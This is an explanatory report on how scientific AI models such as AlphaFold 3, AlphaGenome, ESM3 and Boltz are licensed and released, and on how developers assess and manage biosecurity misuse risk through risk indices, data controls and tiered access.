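| Model | Developer | First release | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a US start-up | September 2024 | Apache 2.0, after an initial non-commercial licence |
| Protenix | ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok | Late 2024 | Apache 2.0 |
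| Boltz-1 | Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | November 2024 | MIT licence |
| OpenFold3 | An academic and industry group that includes AlQuraishi | October 2025, as a preview | Apache 2.0 |

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences allow commercial use, so a drug company can run any of these models without paying. The Chinese company Baidu and the start-up Ligo Biosciences also built versions, according to CBIRT. RosettaCommons' *AtomWorks & RosettaFold3 (in Foundry) now open-source on GitHub* (2025) announced another, which its developers describe as the leading open-source method.

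By February 2026, models based on AlphaFold 3's design nearly matched its accuracy, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Boltz-2, released in 2025, can also predict how strongly a drug candidate binds to a protein. Drug developers need this because a molecule that fits a protein but binds weakly is unlikely to work.

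Five drug companies are also training OpenFold3, an open model, on their private data through a system that keeps each company's data secret, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. AlphaFold 3's terms rule out a project like this, so some of the industry's data is now improving a competing model.

### How long withholding delayed rivals

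University scientists waited six months for AlphaFold 3's weights. Companies never got them and had to wait for other developers to build their own versions. Chai-1 appeared four months after the paper, and Boltz-1 appeared after six, with a licence that let companies use it freely. Companies could have started in May 2024 if Google DeepMind had released everything then under a permissive licence, so withholding it probably delayed them by four to six months, and by longer for tasks on which these early alternatives were less accurate.

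Developers of rival models may have lost less time. Wankowicz and colleagues correctly predicted that turning the pseudocode into working code would take months. But Google DeepMind hadn't released training code even for AlphaFold 2, so a group that wanted to train its own version would probably have had to write that code anyway. OpenFold3's preview took 17 months, and the missing code can explain only part of that time.

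The restrictions may also have encouraged competition. If companies could have used AlphaFold 3 freely, investors and universities would have had less reason to fund copies of it. But at least five teams used staff time and computing power to rebuild a model that already existed.

Withholding the code and weights gave Isomorphic a short head start, but its rivals gained more from the published method, from which they learned what to build.

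### Isomorphic's unreleased model

Isomorphic disclosed much less about its next system, the "drug design engine" IsoDDE. It announced the system on February 10, 2026, in a 27-page technical report that gives little idea of how to build it. The company hasn't released the code, the weights or a public server, and Jaderberg said it had no plans to reveal the method.

Isomorphic Labs reports that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of proteins and ligands unlike those in the training data. It also reports that IsoDDE predicts binding strength better than the best physics-based methods, which need far more time and money.

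AlQuraishi called it a major advance, on the scale of an "AlphaFold 4", but said that outsiders know nothing about the details. Outsiders disagree on whether the secret is the method or the data. Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda pointed out that Isomorphic had tried to get access to other companies' private structures. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, thinks public data would be enough to match the results.

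IsoDDE lends some support to *Nature*'s editorial, because it suggests that journals that demand full openness may sometimes get no paper at all. AlphaFold 3's restricted release gave academics a free server, a detailed method and eventually the weights, while IsoDDE has given them only a level of performance to try to match. But Isomorphic published its report without a journal's endorsement, as AlphaFold 3's critics had said a company should when it wants to keep its methods secret.

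### Four licences compared

A scientist who can download a model may still not be allowed to use it for a particular project. The table compares the terms for AlphaGenome, AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Boltz. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, can predict a protein's properties or design new proteins. The ESM3 column covers the model's free API under EvolutionaryScale's *Terms of Use* (2025).

| Clause | AlphaGenome | AlphaFold 3 weights | ESM3 free API | Boltz, under the MIT licence |
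|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | No, except through Google Cloud | No | No, except under a separate licence | Yes |
| Training other models on the outputs | June 2025: no similar models. November 2026: no models at all | No similar models | No similar models | Yes |
| Clinical use | No | No | No | No ban in the licence |
| Passing on the weights | Yes, to non-commercial users, with the terms attached | Only within the user's organization | The API doesn't provide them | Yes, with the copyright notice |
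| Publishing the outputs | Yes, with a notice of the terms | Yes, with a notice of the terms | Yes, with credit to the company | Yes |

Google's terms for the free versions of AlphaGenome and AlphaFold 3 depend on both who the user is and what the project is for. A company can't use them even for research it plans to give away, and the only exception is for journalism. EvolutionaryScale's definition of commercial use depends more on the purpose of the work. It includes patenting or licensing a result for drug development, so a university that patents a protein designed with the free API would break the terms.

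Google lets AlphaGenome users share the model's weights with other non-commercial groups, although TACC doesn't share them. AlphaFold 3 users must get the weights directly from Google. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form, every file contains an identifier tied to the application, so Google could trace a leaked copy to the person who first downloaded it.

Google can also withdraw permission after a project has finished. Under the June 2025 API terms, if Google DeepMind ends a scientist's access for a breach, the scientist must delete all AlphaGenome predictions and make everyone who received them, except scientific journals, do the same. If Google causes the user a loss, it is liable for at most $500 in total.

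The MIT licence is less than a page long. Users may run, change, share and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice, and the developers accept no liability. It contains no rules about predictions, so users don't need legal advice before sharing a table of results.

### AlphaGenome's wider ban on training

Google has widened its ban on training other models with AlphaGenome's predictions. The June 2025 API terms applied the ban only to models "for predicting the effects of genetic variants similar to AlphaGenome". By November 2026, Google DeepMind was telling users in its FAQs that they must not train any machine learning model on API outputs or Atlas scores.

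Suppose a university team wants to build a model that predicts which patients will respond to an asthma drug, using their age, symptoms and AlphaGenome variant scores. The 2025 wording probably allowed this as research, because the model would predict a drug response, not the effects of variants. The 2026 wording rules it out, even though the model wouldn't compete with AlphaGenome. Many ordinary statistical tools in genetics count as machine learning, so a strict reading would stop a lot of routine research.

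The terms for the downloadable weights, dated December 2025, are harder to interpret. In the opening summary, Google DeepMind bans training other models unless the terms expressly permit it. But training isn't in the detailed list of restrictions, and other clauses let users modify and share "derivatives", which include models trained to imitate AlphaGenome. A university could reasonably conclude that it may build a small, fast imitation for non-commercial use, but it should ask Google first because the summary suggests that it may not.

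Google DeepMind built its AVI score with this kind of training. An outside team that tried to build a better score the same way would have broken both the 2025 and the 2026 rules.

### Commercial use of the downloadable AVI scores

The file of AVI scores that Switzerland Omics describes can be used without the model, an API key or Google's computers. In practice, a diagnostics company could add the scores to its own software in an afternoon.

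Commercial use of Atlas scores would need permission first, because Google DeepMind's FAQs limit the scores to non-commercial research and make no exception for downloaded files. The Next Web (2026) reports that commercial access will come through Google Cloud.

The Atlas preprint doesn't remove the restriction, because an open licence on a preprint covers the article, not a separate dataset with its own terms. Google's API terms let AlphaGenome predictions reach companies indirectly through a scientific publication. A company scientist may read a published score, but Google's terms for outputs still apply to using it. A company that wants to build the scores into a product should get written permission.

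Companies have a clearer route to AlphaGenome 2. Google normally bars customers from using preview versions of its AI products commercially, but Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* exempt AlphaGenome 2. A drug company that Google admits to the private preview can therefore use the model in commercial projects.

### Four users

#### A university laboratory with company funding

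Whether a laboratory funded by a company can use AlphaGenome and AlphaFold 3 depends on what the company gets in return. If the company makes a donation and has no claim on the results, the laboratory probably can, because it isn't working on the company's behalf. But many sponsored research contracts let the company see results early or license any inventions. Google forbids AlphaGenome users to share predictions with companies before publication or to give companies rights in them, so a contract like that would rule out using AlphaGenome.

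EvolutionaryScale is stricter, because its terms exclude all company-sponsored research, whatever the contract says about the results. They also let EvolutionaryScale use and commercialize the sequences that people enter, so there are risks for a laboratory in submitting an unpublished protein.

Monash University's *AlphaFold 3* guide advises researchers to seek legal advice if their project has or may have commercial interests. A laboratory without easy access to a lawyer may be better off using Boltz, even if another model is slightly more accurate.

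#### A start-up

A five-person biotechnology company can't use any of the free versions of AlphaGenome, AlphaFold 3 or ESM3. It can pay for AlphaGenome on Google Cloud and buy a licence for ESM3. Google's public terms include no commercial licence for AlphaFold 3's weights. The company may reuse the AlphaFold 3 code, but it would have to train its own weights, which few small companies can afford.

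A founder who also works at a university can't get around the licence restrictions by running the company's proteins through a university account. For protein structures, the company should start with Boltz-2, Chai-1 or Protenix. AlphaFold 3's restrictions matter little to it now that close substitutes are free. The AlphaGenome restrictions are a bigger problem because the Atlas has no obvious free equivalent of the same size.

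#### A hospital geneticist

A geneticist at a public or nonprofit hospital can use AlphaGenome for research, including choosing which variant to test in the laboratory. If the experiment shows that the variant disrupts a gene, the geneticist can base a diagnosis on that result, but can't use the AlphaGenome score as part of the evidence for a diagnosis or treatment.

This is hard to apply, because the same person may run a research study in the morning and sign patients' reports in the afternoon. The hospital should keep AlphaGenome scores out of the software that produces clinical reports, so nobody relies on them by accident. A geneticist at a for-profit hospital can't use the free versions, even for research.

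Boltz's licence doesn't mention clinical use, but medical device laws and laboratory standards still apply. A hospital would also have to show that the predictions are reliable enough to use for patients.

#### A developer of a rival model

Google and EvolutionaryScale both forbid developers to use their models' predictions to train similar models. Researchers have determined the structures of only a small share of known proteins by experiment, so developers often add predictions from an existing model, which are easier to obtain, to their training data. Google DeepMind itself trained AlphaFold 3 partly on predictions from AlphaFold 2, but its terms forbid others to use AlphaFold 3 in this way.

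The ban hasn't stopped competitors, because they can train on public experimental structures and on predictions from models with permissive licences. They can also train variant models on public measurements, although AlphaGenome's developers had the computing power to produce far more predictions than most rivals. Google may also find a breach hard to prove, because a model trained on predictions copied from several published papers might show no obvious trace of them.

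### The EU AI Act's research exemption

The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems and models that developers create and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts most research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A university that builds a variant model only for research can therefore avoid the Act's documentation and risk management requirements.

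The exemption depends on the model's purpose, while Google's licences also depend on who the user is. A drug company's internal research tool may be exempt from the Act, yet the company still can't use AlphaFold 3's weights. A nonprofit hospital meets Google's definition of a non-commercial user, but if it uses a model to diagnose patients, the model no longer serves only research. The hospital or the developer may then have to meet the Act's rules for high-risk systems, as well as medical device law.

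A ban on clinical use may help a developer show that it intended a model only for research. The ban is weaker evidence if the developer also sells the model for other purposes or builds it into a consumer product. The exemption does not change contracts, so a scientist whose project falls outside the Act must still follow the licence.

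## Judging whether a model could help someone cause harm

Before choosing a release route, a developer also has to judge how much harm someone who ignores the licence could do with the model. For most scientific models, the answer is very little. The main concern is biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data to predict or design sequences, structures or functions. Some are dual use, meaning they can be used for both good and harm. For example, a tool that predicts how a new virus will behave could help a vaccine team prepare for it, or help an attacker make a more dangerous one.

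### Capability and the chance of success

Carter and Butchello divide misuse risk into two parts. The first is the tool's capability, meaning what it can do that an attacker would want. The second is the chance that someone would succeed in causing harm with it, which also depends on that person's skills, equipment, money and time. For example, a very capable model may be useless to someone without a laboratory.

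A rough formula combines the two:

added harm = people who try × [(chance of success × harm done) with the tool − (chance of success × harm done) without it]

Nobody can put reliable numbers into this formula, but it distinguishes two kinds of danger. A chatbot that explains laboratory methods would mainly raise the chance of success. A design tool might leave that chance unchanged and raise the harm done by the few people who already have the skills. Doubling either the chance of success or the harm has the same effect on the total. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that policies designed for chatbots may do little about the second danger.

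The last part of the formula is easy to forget. Attackers can already use everything that is public, so another model of a common type adds almost nothing to what they can do, but the first model to do something new and dangerous could add a lot.

Estimating the chance of success takes knowledge of how weapons programs work and where they get stuck, which few model developers have. Carter and Butchello recommend working with biosecurity experts. A developer who can't find any can still assess capability, by checking the tool against a published list of misuse scenarios and then looking for three features that increase concern:

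- The developer trained or tested the model on new experimental data, especially data about pathogens.
- The model can produce working designs that differ greatly from anything in nature.
- The model works across many kinds of organisms.

### The Global Risk Index

The list of scenarios comes from the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the research institute RAND Europe published in September 2025. The team defined eight categories of tools, including protein engineering, vaccine design and predicting pathogen properties. It found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and chose 57 of the most advanced for detailed scoring (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*).

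In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a hackathon project that built on the Index, Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) gave each of the 57 tools a combined score for its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability. They put 13 tools (23%) in the top category, "Red", for which they recommended action. Another 15 were "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up, and the other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the Red tools, so at least eight of the 13, were open source.

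The 23% doesn't apply to biological tools in general, because the team picked the 57 for being advanced. The 13 Red tools are about 1% of all the tools the team found, although some of the unscored ones might also have rated Red. The figure for open tools also needs care because availability is part of the score, so an open tool was presumably more likely to be placed in the top category than an equally capable closed one.

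The Index doesn't name the tools it scored. Manlangit and colleagues assume this was deliberate, because a ranked list could help an attacker choose a tool. But without the names, developers can't look up their own tools, and outsiders can't challenge a score they think is wrong.

The results will also date quickly, because most of the 57 tools had come out in the 18 months before the research. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a planned replacement that RAND will update continuously. RAND will publish summaries and share the detailed assessments with trusted governments. It also plans a calculator that will estimate a model's risk from the features and release plans a developer enters, but stresses that the result won't be a safety certificate.

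### How many models have safeguards

*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by the research institute Epoch AI, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only 3.2% of them, about 38 models, had a documented safeguard against misuse, such as a filter on outputs, a restriction on users or the removal of dangerous training data.

More than half of those 38 were frontier large language models, the general models behind chat assistants. Safeguards were present in 95% of frontier models, but in only 1.4% of the more specialized biological models, or about 17 models. Villalobos and Atanasov's earlier *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* gave a similar result, finding safeguards in fewer than 3% of more than 360 models.

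Epoch AI used a language model to extract most of the data from papers. Its staff checked every reported safeguard by hand but gave only 72 models a full manual review, so some safeguards may be missing from the count. The count also excludes safeguards that developers never wrote about.

A model without safeguards isn't necessarily dangerous. Many of the models in the database do things like predict whether a drug candidate will bind to a protein, and most of those probably need no safeguards. The lack of documented risk assessments is more worrying. Only 2.5% of the models had one, and without one, neither the developer nor anyone else can tell whether a model is harmless.

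The count doesn't measure whether the safeguards work. Epoch AI points out that some are easy to remove, especially when the weights are public. About 23% of the models have public weights, and only 3.8% are available solely through an API, where the developer can keep a filter in place.

### Leaving dangerous data out of training

Governments often decide which general AI models need scrutiny by how much computing power was used to train them, on the theory that models trained with more can do more. GovAI doubts that this works for biological tools. Epoch AI found that even the largest biology-specific training runs used about a hundredth of the computing power of frontier AI models, and that a shortage of good data seems to limit progress more than a lack of computing power does. If so, developers can limit what a model can do by choosing its training data.

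Two well-known models were trained without some viral data. Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute, learned to predict the next letter in DNA from about 9 trillion letters from all the main branches of life. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants. EvolutionaryScale removed viral proteins, among other data, before training the open version of its protein model ESM3.

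Both models became worse at tasks involving the missing viruses, according to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026). Later work, including *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), found that omitting the viruses is a weak safeguard for models with public weights, because further training can restore some of the lost ability.

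Excluding data also makes a model less useful to some legitimate users. A team developing antiviral drugs would benefit from a model with knowledge of viruses, but the team loses the same abilities an attacker does. Users who study human genes or design industrial enzymes lose very little, so exclusion affects legitimate users least when a model's main purpose has nothing to do with pathogens.

### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

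Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the most dangerous data before any developer can train on it. In February 2026, some of them proposed in *Science* doing this through five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which would apply only to newly created data. The name is modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond.

| Level | Data covered, in general terms | Who could use the data | Examples of security |
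|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General data on the genes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users who go through managed access | Access logs, limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Data on the traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with an accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
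| BDL-3 | Data on the traits of viruses likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular use | A secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on changes that make possible pandemic viruses more dangerous | Users who pass screening in advance | A secure environment with the strictest checks |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data and can take away only results that someone has checked. OpenSAFELY in England already handles health records this way. Most of these environments have far too little computing power to train a large model. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the US Congress fund a shared environment so that small laboratories could afford to comply.

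They also want an independent board to write the rules, with fixed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. They cite the US National Institutes of Health, where committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary.

The plan could make it safer to release weights. If an attacker can't get the data needed to restore a model's missing abilities, leaving those data out of training becomes a much stronger safeguard. But data that are already public would stay public, so this applies mostly to abilities that depend on future experiments.

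Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge a scientific weakness in their levels, which are based on the assumption that a model needs detailed measurements of how viruses behave to learn the most dangerous skills. Some models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone. If future models can learn enough from ordinary sequence data, controls on the higher levels would protect much less, and the team says it would have to revise the levels.

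*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia academic, notes that access controls conflict with scientists' need to share data quickly and widely during an outbreak. The proposal would lift the restrictions for pathogens that are causing a significant outbreak. That helps once officials have recognized the outbreak, but in the first days perhaps nobody will know that it is significant.

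The controls could also push research to countries without such rules, where laboratories could publish the same kinds of data. A single public copy would defeat the restriction. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that the system can work in the long run only if all countries with major biology laboratories adopt similar rules. That condition is hard to meet, but partial adoption could still slow the spread of the most dangerous data, because producing them requires expensive experiments.

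### The case for holding back weights

People who favor restrictions point out that a developer can't recall released weights if the model proves dangerous, whereas holding back a harmless model for a year deprives scientists of it only for that year. A developer therefore has to consider what the model could do in five years, when users may have better data and software to combine with it.

Design tools are improving. Developers have used the RFdiffusion model to design proteins that attach to their targets about as strongly as antibody drugs do, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes using Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, to design new genes that work. Zakaria points to an experiment in which researchers used a model to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then produced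 working viruses. Those viruses don't infect people, but the experiment showed that a model can design a whole genome, not just part of one.

AI agents could also reduce the skill that these tools require. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, describes biological tools as components of increasingly automated workflows. Zakaria argues that connecting these tools to general AI could lower the barriers to misuse. Many more people may later be able to use a model that only 500 specialists can run today, and a developer who has published the weights can't prevent that.

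Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that open tools and data from universities are more concerning than those of drug companies, which are mostly private already. This supports the argument in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that the best time for governments and developers to examine a model is between training and release, because after release they have few ways to act on what they find.

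### The case for open release

Supporters of openness answer that designing something on a computer is the easy part. An attacker would still have to make it, keep it working and test it, which takes practical laboratory skills that people usually learn from experienced colleagues. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the available research and found many of the studies speculative or weak in their methods. It concluded that neither the language models nor the biological tools of the time posed an immediate risk.

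NTI reports that general biological models still do badly on cases unlike their training data, particularly when predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. The 2025 study that criticized data exclusion also concluded that Evo 2's abilities were too limited for attackers to exploit easily.

Open models also help people defend against harm. Scientists developing vaccines, drugs and tests can adapt an open model to a new disease without asking permission. Outsiders can also look for errors and dangerous abilities that the developer missed, which is hard to do through a restricted server, as AlphaFold 3's critics found.

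Holding back a model may only delay others. For example, rivals produced usable alternatives to AlphaFold 3 within four to six months of its publication. This argument is strong when the training data are public and the method is known. It is much weaker for a model trained on unique experiments, because a rival would have to repeat them first.

Universities also reward openness. The University of Virginia academic, who sits on promotion committees, writes that it took years to persuade the committees to value open-source software, and doubts that most would give similar credit for a managed release. A university scientist who restricts a model may therefore do extra work and get less recognition for it, which helps explain why voluntary restrictions are rare.

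### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best direct test of the laboratory-skill argument is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks modelled on skills used in virology. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

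The main outcome was how many people completed a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. Both rates were low even though the organizers had given participants a fully equipped laboratory.

Chatbots did seem to help with parts of the work. On one basic task, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference could be due to chance. The chatbot group got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean chatbots made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because videos show how to do physical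 tasks.

The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to finish. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The chatbots used in the trial are also out of date. In April 2026 SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5, which scored higher than every human expert on its written biology tests. The trial showed that high scores on written tests don't guarantee that a model will help with lab work, but newer models might produce a different result. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that the tests AI companies run provide no strong evidence that chatbots can enable amateurs to build biological weapons, largely because the tests reveal little either way.

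The trial tested whether chatbots help beginners carry out known procedures, so it doesn't show how much design tools would help someone cause harm. Design tools produce new sequences or structures, and the people most able to use them are trained scientists. To measure their effect, researchers would need to compare experts working with and without them on harmless design problems. The trial does support part of the case for openness, because it shows that beginners usually fail even with good information and equipment.

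Much of this evidence comes from a small field. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, supported Carter and Butchello's framework and both of Epoch AI's counts, and helped fund the trial. The trial's low estimate suggests this funding doesn't determine the results, but more studies with other funders would be useful.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since even Bloomfield and colleagues would leave nearly all biological data unrestricted. Released weights can't be recalled, but this is equally true of harmless models, so it is a decisive argument against release only when a model has a serious capability for harm. For the few models that might have one, there is too little evidence on laboratory skill to justify releasing the weights without a proper assessment.

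### AlphaGenome, a structure predictor and a genome-design model

The same questions give different answers for three kinds of models.

| Question | AlphaGenome | Protein structure predictor | General genome-design model, such as Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it produce? | Predicted effects of DNA changes | Predicted shapes of molecules | New DNA sequences, as well as predictions |
| What did it learn from? | Human and mouse data | Known proteins from many organisms | Genomes from all the main branches of life, without certain viruses |
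| Can it create new designs? | No, but it can score them | No, but it can check them | Yes |
| Are there public substitutes? | Some, mostly weaker | Several of similar quality | Few with the same range |
| How high is the concern? | Very low | Low | Higher, and uncertain |

AlphaGenome has none of the three features to a worrying degree. Its data come from experiments on human and mouse cells, not pathogens, and it predicts how those cells read their DNA. Wrong or misunderstood predictions could harm patients, which is a reason to give clear warnings but not to withhold the weights. AlphaGenome 2 covers more cell types but the same kind of biology, so its risk of deliberate misuse should be about as low.

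A structure predictor covers more organisms, and a designer can use it as part of a larger process to check whether a new protein, beneficial or harmful, is likely to fold as intended. Carter and Butchello nevertheless give a similar kind of model, one that predicts whether proteins will interact, as their example of the lowest risk. Boltz, Chai-1 and Protenix are already free to download, so another predictor of the same quality adds very little to what people can already do. The developer should reassess the risk if it later trains the model on new pathogen experiments.

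A general genome-design model needs the most care because it can produce new designs and works across many organisms. Carter and Butchello place an example of such a model, not yet tested experimentally, in only the second-lowest of their four risk levels. They would consider a higher level once experiments show that its designs work. A publishable laboratory success can therefore also be a reason to reconsider the model's release.

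Evo 2's developers assessed its risks before they published the weights. Other developers who plan to publish weights should test more than the version they intend to release. *The time window before biological AI spreads* recommends allowing for the capabilities a model might gain from additional data, and the tests should also cover the agents and other tools people are likely to combine with it. Outside biosecurity experts should run or review the most sensitive tests, and the developer should keep the details private.

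If the results are unclear, the developer can offer the model through an API first and publish the weights later if the evidence is reassuring.

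## Access tiers, user checks and monitoring

A developer who finds that a model carries some risk can use managed access, a middle course between publishing the weights and keeping the model private. Only users who meet stated criteria can use the tool, and the criteria are stricter for riskier tools. In January 2026 Carter and Butchello proposed such a system for biological AI tools in their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). They drew on contributions from more than 30 experts and on case studies of six organizations that had tried or considered managed access. They didn't test how many dangerous users the checks would stop or how many honest users the checks would turn away.

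### The four risk levels

For each of the framework's four risk levels, Carter and Butchello recommend who should have access to the full model (code, data and weights) and who should have access only through an API that somebody oversees.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
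| 2, low | A general model trained on sequences from many kinds of organisms, whose abilities nobody has confirmed by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

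The level 3 example, a model of one medical virus, ranks above a general model of life because the general model has a wider range but no proven ability comparable to helping a virus escape immunity. The virus is adeno-associated virus, which doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells. Some patients are already immune to it, so a variant that escapes immunity could make gene therapy work for them. The same ability would be dangerous in a harmful virus, but the virus model probably couldn't transfer it to other viruses.

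The framework's central claim, shown in the last column, is that from level 2 upward, an API user needs to pass only the checks that would apply to the full model one level lower. Carter and Butchello argue that a developer who keeps the model on its own computers can monitor use and keep safeguards in place, and so can admit more people at the same risk. For example, anyone could use a level 2 model through an API, including an amateur with no institution, but only people who had passed a check could download it.

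The argument is sound, but how much an API reduces risk is a matter of judgment. No evidence shows that the reduction is exactly one level, and it depends on real oversight. Carter and Butchello say that hosts should, whenever possible, accept reproducing or extending a model as a legitimate reason for full access. Some APIs meet part of this need by letting users fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, but the host then has to monitor the fine-tuning too.

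The levels also affect what people may do with a full model after they receive it. At level 1, Carter and Butchello suggest an open licence such as the MIT licence. At level 2, recipients could pass the model on only to other identifiable, legitimate users. At levels 3 and 4, they couldn't share it at all, and the developer might ask them to sign the terms instead of clicking to accept them, or keep the weights in a protected computing environment that blocks downloads.

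### The checks at each level

Level 1 needs no checks. At level 2, the host automatically confirms an email address or phone number, then checks whether the applicant is connected to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological AI. An institutional email address is the easiest proof. Applicants can also show that they belong to a relevant group or give a reasonable explanation of their affiliation. If the host has never heard of the institution, it can look for a website or other public evidence.

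Level 3 adds closer vetting of the applicant. The host might speak to them by video or check a government ID. It also looks for evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications, conference talks, an employer with a relevant mission, or an ORCID (a free number that identifies a researcher across publications). Applicants would also complete training on preventing misuse if a suitable course exists.

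At level 4, the host also checks the project. It can look at grant documents, ask how the institution oversees the work, or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from those used by companies that make DNA to order. The level 2 checks resemble the ones those companies run when a customer orders a harmless sequence. When an order resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, the companies go further than level 4 and often ask for a biosafety officer's signed approval. Lighter checks make sense for software because it produces only a design.

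### Three applicants

Suppose three people with honest reasons apply for the full version of a model: a postdoc at a large university, an independent researcher, and a scientist at a new institute in a low-income country. The table shows how each would probably fare if the host followed the framework.

| Check | University postdoc | Independent researcher | Scientist at a new institute |
|---|---|---|---|
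| Level 2: email and affiliation | Passes with a university email address | Needs to show membership of a relevant group or explain the situation | Passes if the institute has its own email addresses or a website |
| Level 3: identity and scientific record | Passes with an ID and a publication | Passes with past publications, but has a harder time without them | Passes with past publications, though the host may need to look into the institute |
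| Level 4: documented project | Passes when a supervisor confirms the grant | Probably fails without a partner institution | Can pass with a funder's letter, if the host accepts the institute's oversight |

The postdoc's application is the easiest for a host to process, partly because software can recognize a university email address. The address shows that the postdoc belongs to a known organization that could investigate a complaint, but not that the postdoc is trustworthy.

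The independent researcher can meet the checks reasonably well until level 4, where every suggested check involves a funder or an institution. Such checks are defensible for the weights of a model trained on dangerous pathogens. The researcher could still apply to use that model through an API, which requires only the level 3 checks.

Whether the scientist at the new institute gets access depends most on who reviews the application. An automated system might reject an unfamiliar email address, while a person could find the institute's founding announcement, call its director and approve the request. Carter and Butchello allow for such approvals by accepting a "reasonable explanation" when other evidence is missing, but they admit that the decision depends on the good faith of whoever makes it.

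### How AlphaGenome and AlphaFold 3 check users

To download AlphaGenome's weights, a user logs in to Hugging Face, fills in a few fields and accepts the terms. Hugging Face processes these requests immediately, which leaves no time for review. Google DeepMind instead relies on users, who confirm by using the weights that they don't live in an embargoed country and that Google has never ended their access to AlphaGenome for breaking its terms. The scientist at the new institute could therefore have the weights within minutes, or be excluded because of the country's relations with the United States.

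Getting AlphaFold 3's weights takes longer. Applicants must give an organizational email address, their country of residence, and the name, country and website of a non-commercial organization. If the organization has no website, a LinkedIn page or an official company listing will do. Google DeepMind grants access at its sole discretion and aims to answer within two or three business days, which suggests that a person reviews each request. Boston University warns its researchers that its computing staff can't intervene if Google DeepMind rejects their request.

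The postdoc should have no trouble with this form, and the option of a LinkedIn page helps the scientist at the new institute. The independent researcher can't complete it without an affiliation. The AlphaGenome API is easier for the independent researcher because Google DeepMind allows individuals to use it for non-commercial work.

These checks have little to do with biological risk. Both models are close to level 1, where Carter and Butchello would require no checks. AlphaFold 3 has the stricter process because Google DeepMind wants to keep companies from using it. Its form has no question about the applicant's project or scientific record, so a developer with a riskier model would need a different one.

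### The Microsoft and IBBIS scheme

A scheme that restricts access to sensitive data and code from a study of AI and biosecurity is a closer match for levels 3 and 4. Scientists at Microsoft and other organizations published the study in *Science* in October 2025, and Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how outsiders can get the restricted material. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, handles the requests. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request.

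The team sorted the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Approved scientists sign an agreement that includes a nondisclosure promise before they receive any material.

Under the scheme, IBBIS can release material more widely if the risk declines, and another trusted organization will take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work indefinitely. Few developers plan this far ahead. Without a review date, a restriction can stay in place after the reason for it has gone, and honest scientists can be left with nobody to ask for access if a scheme runs out of money.

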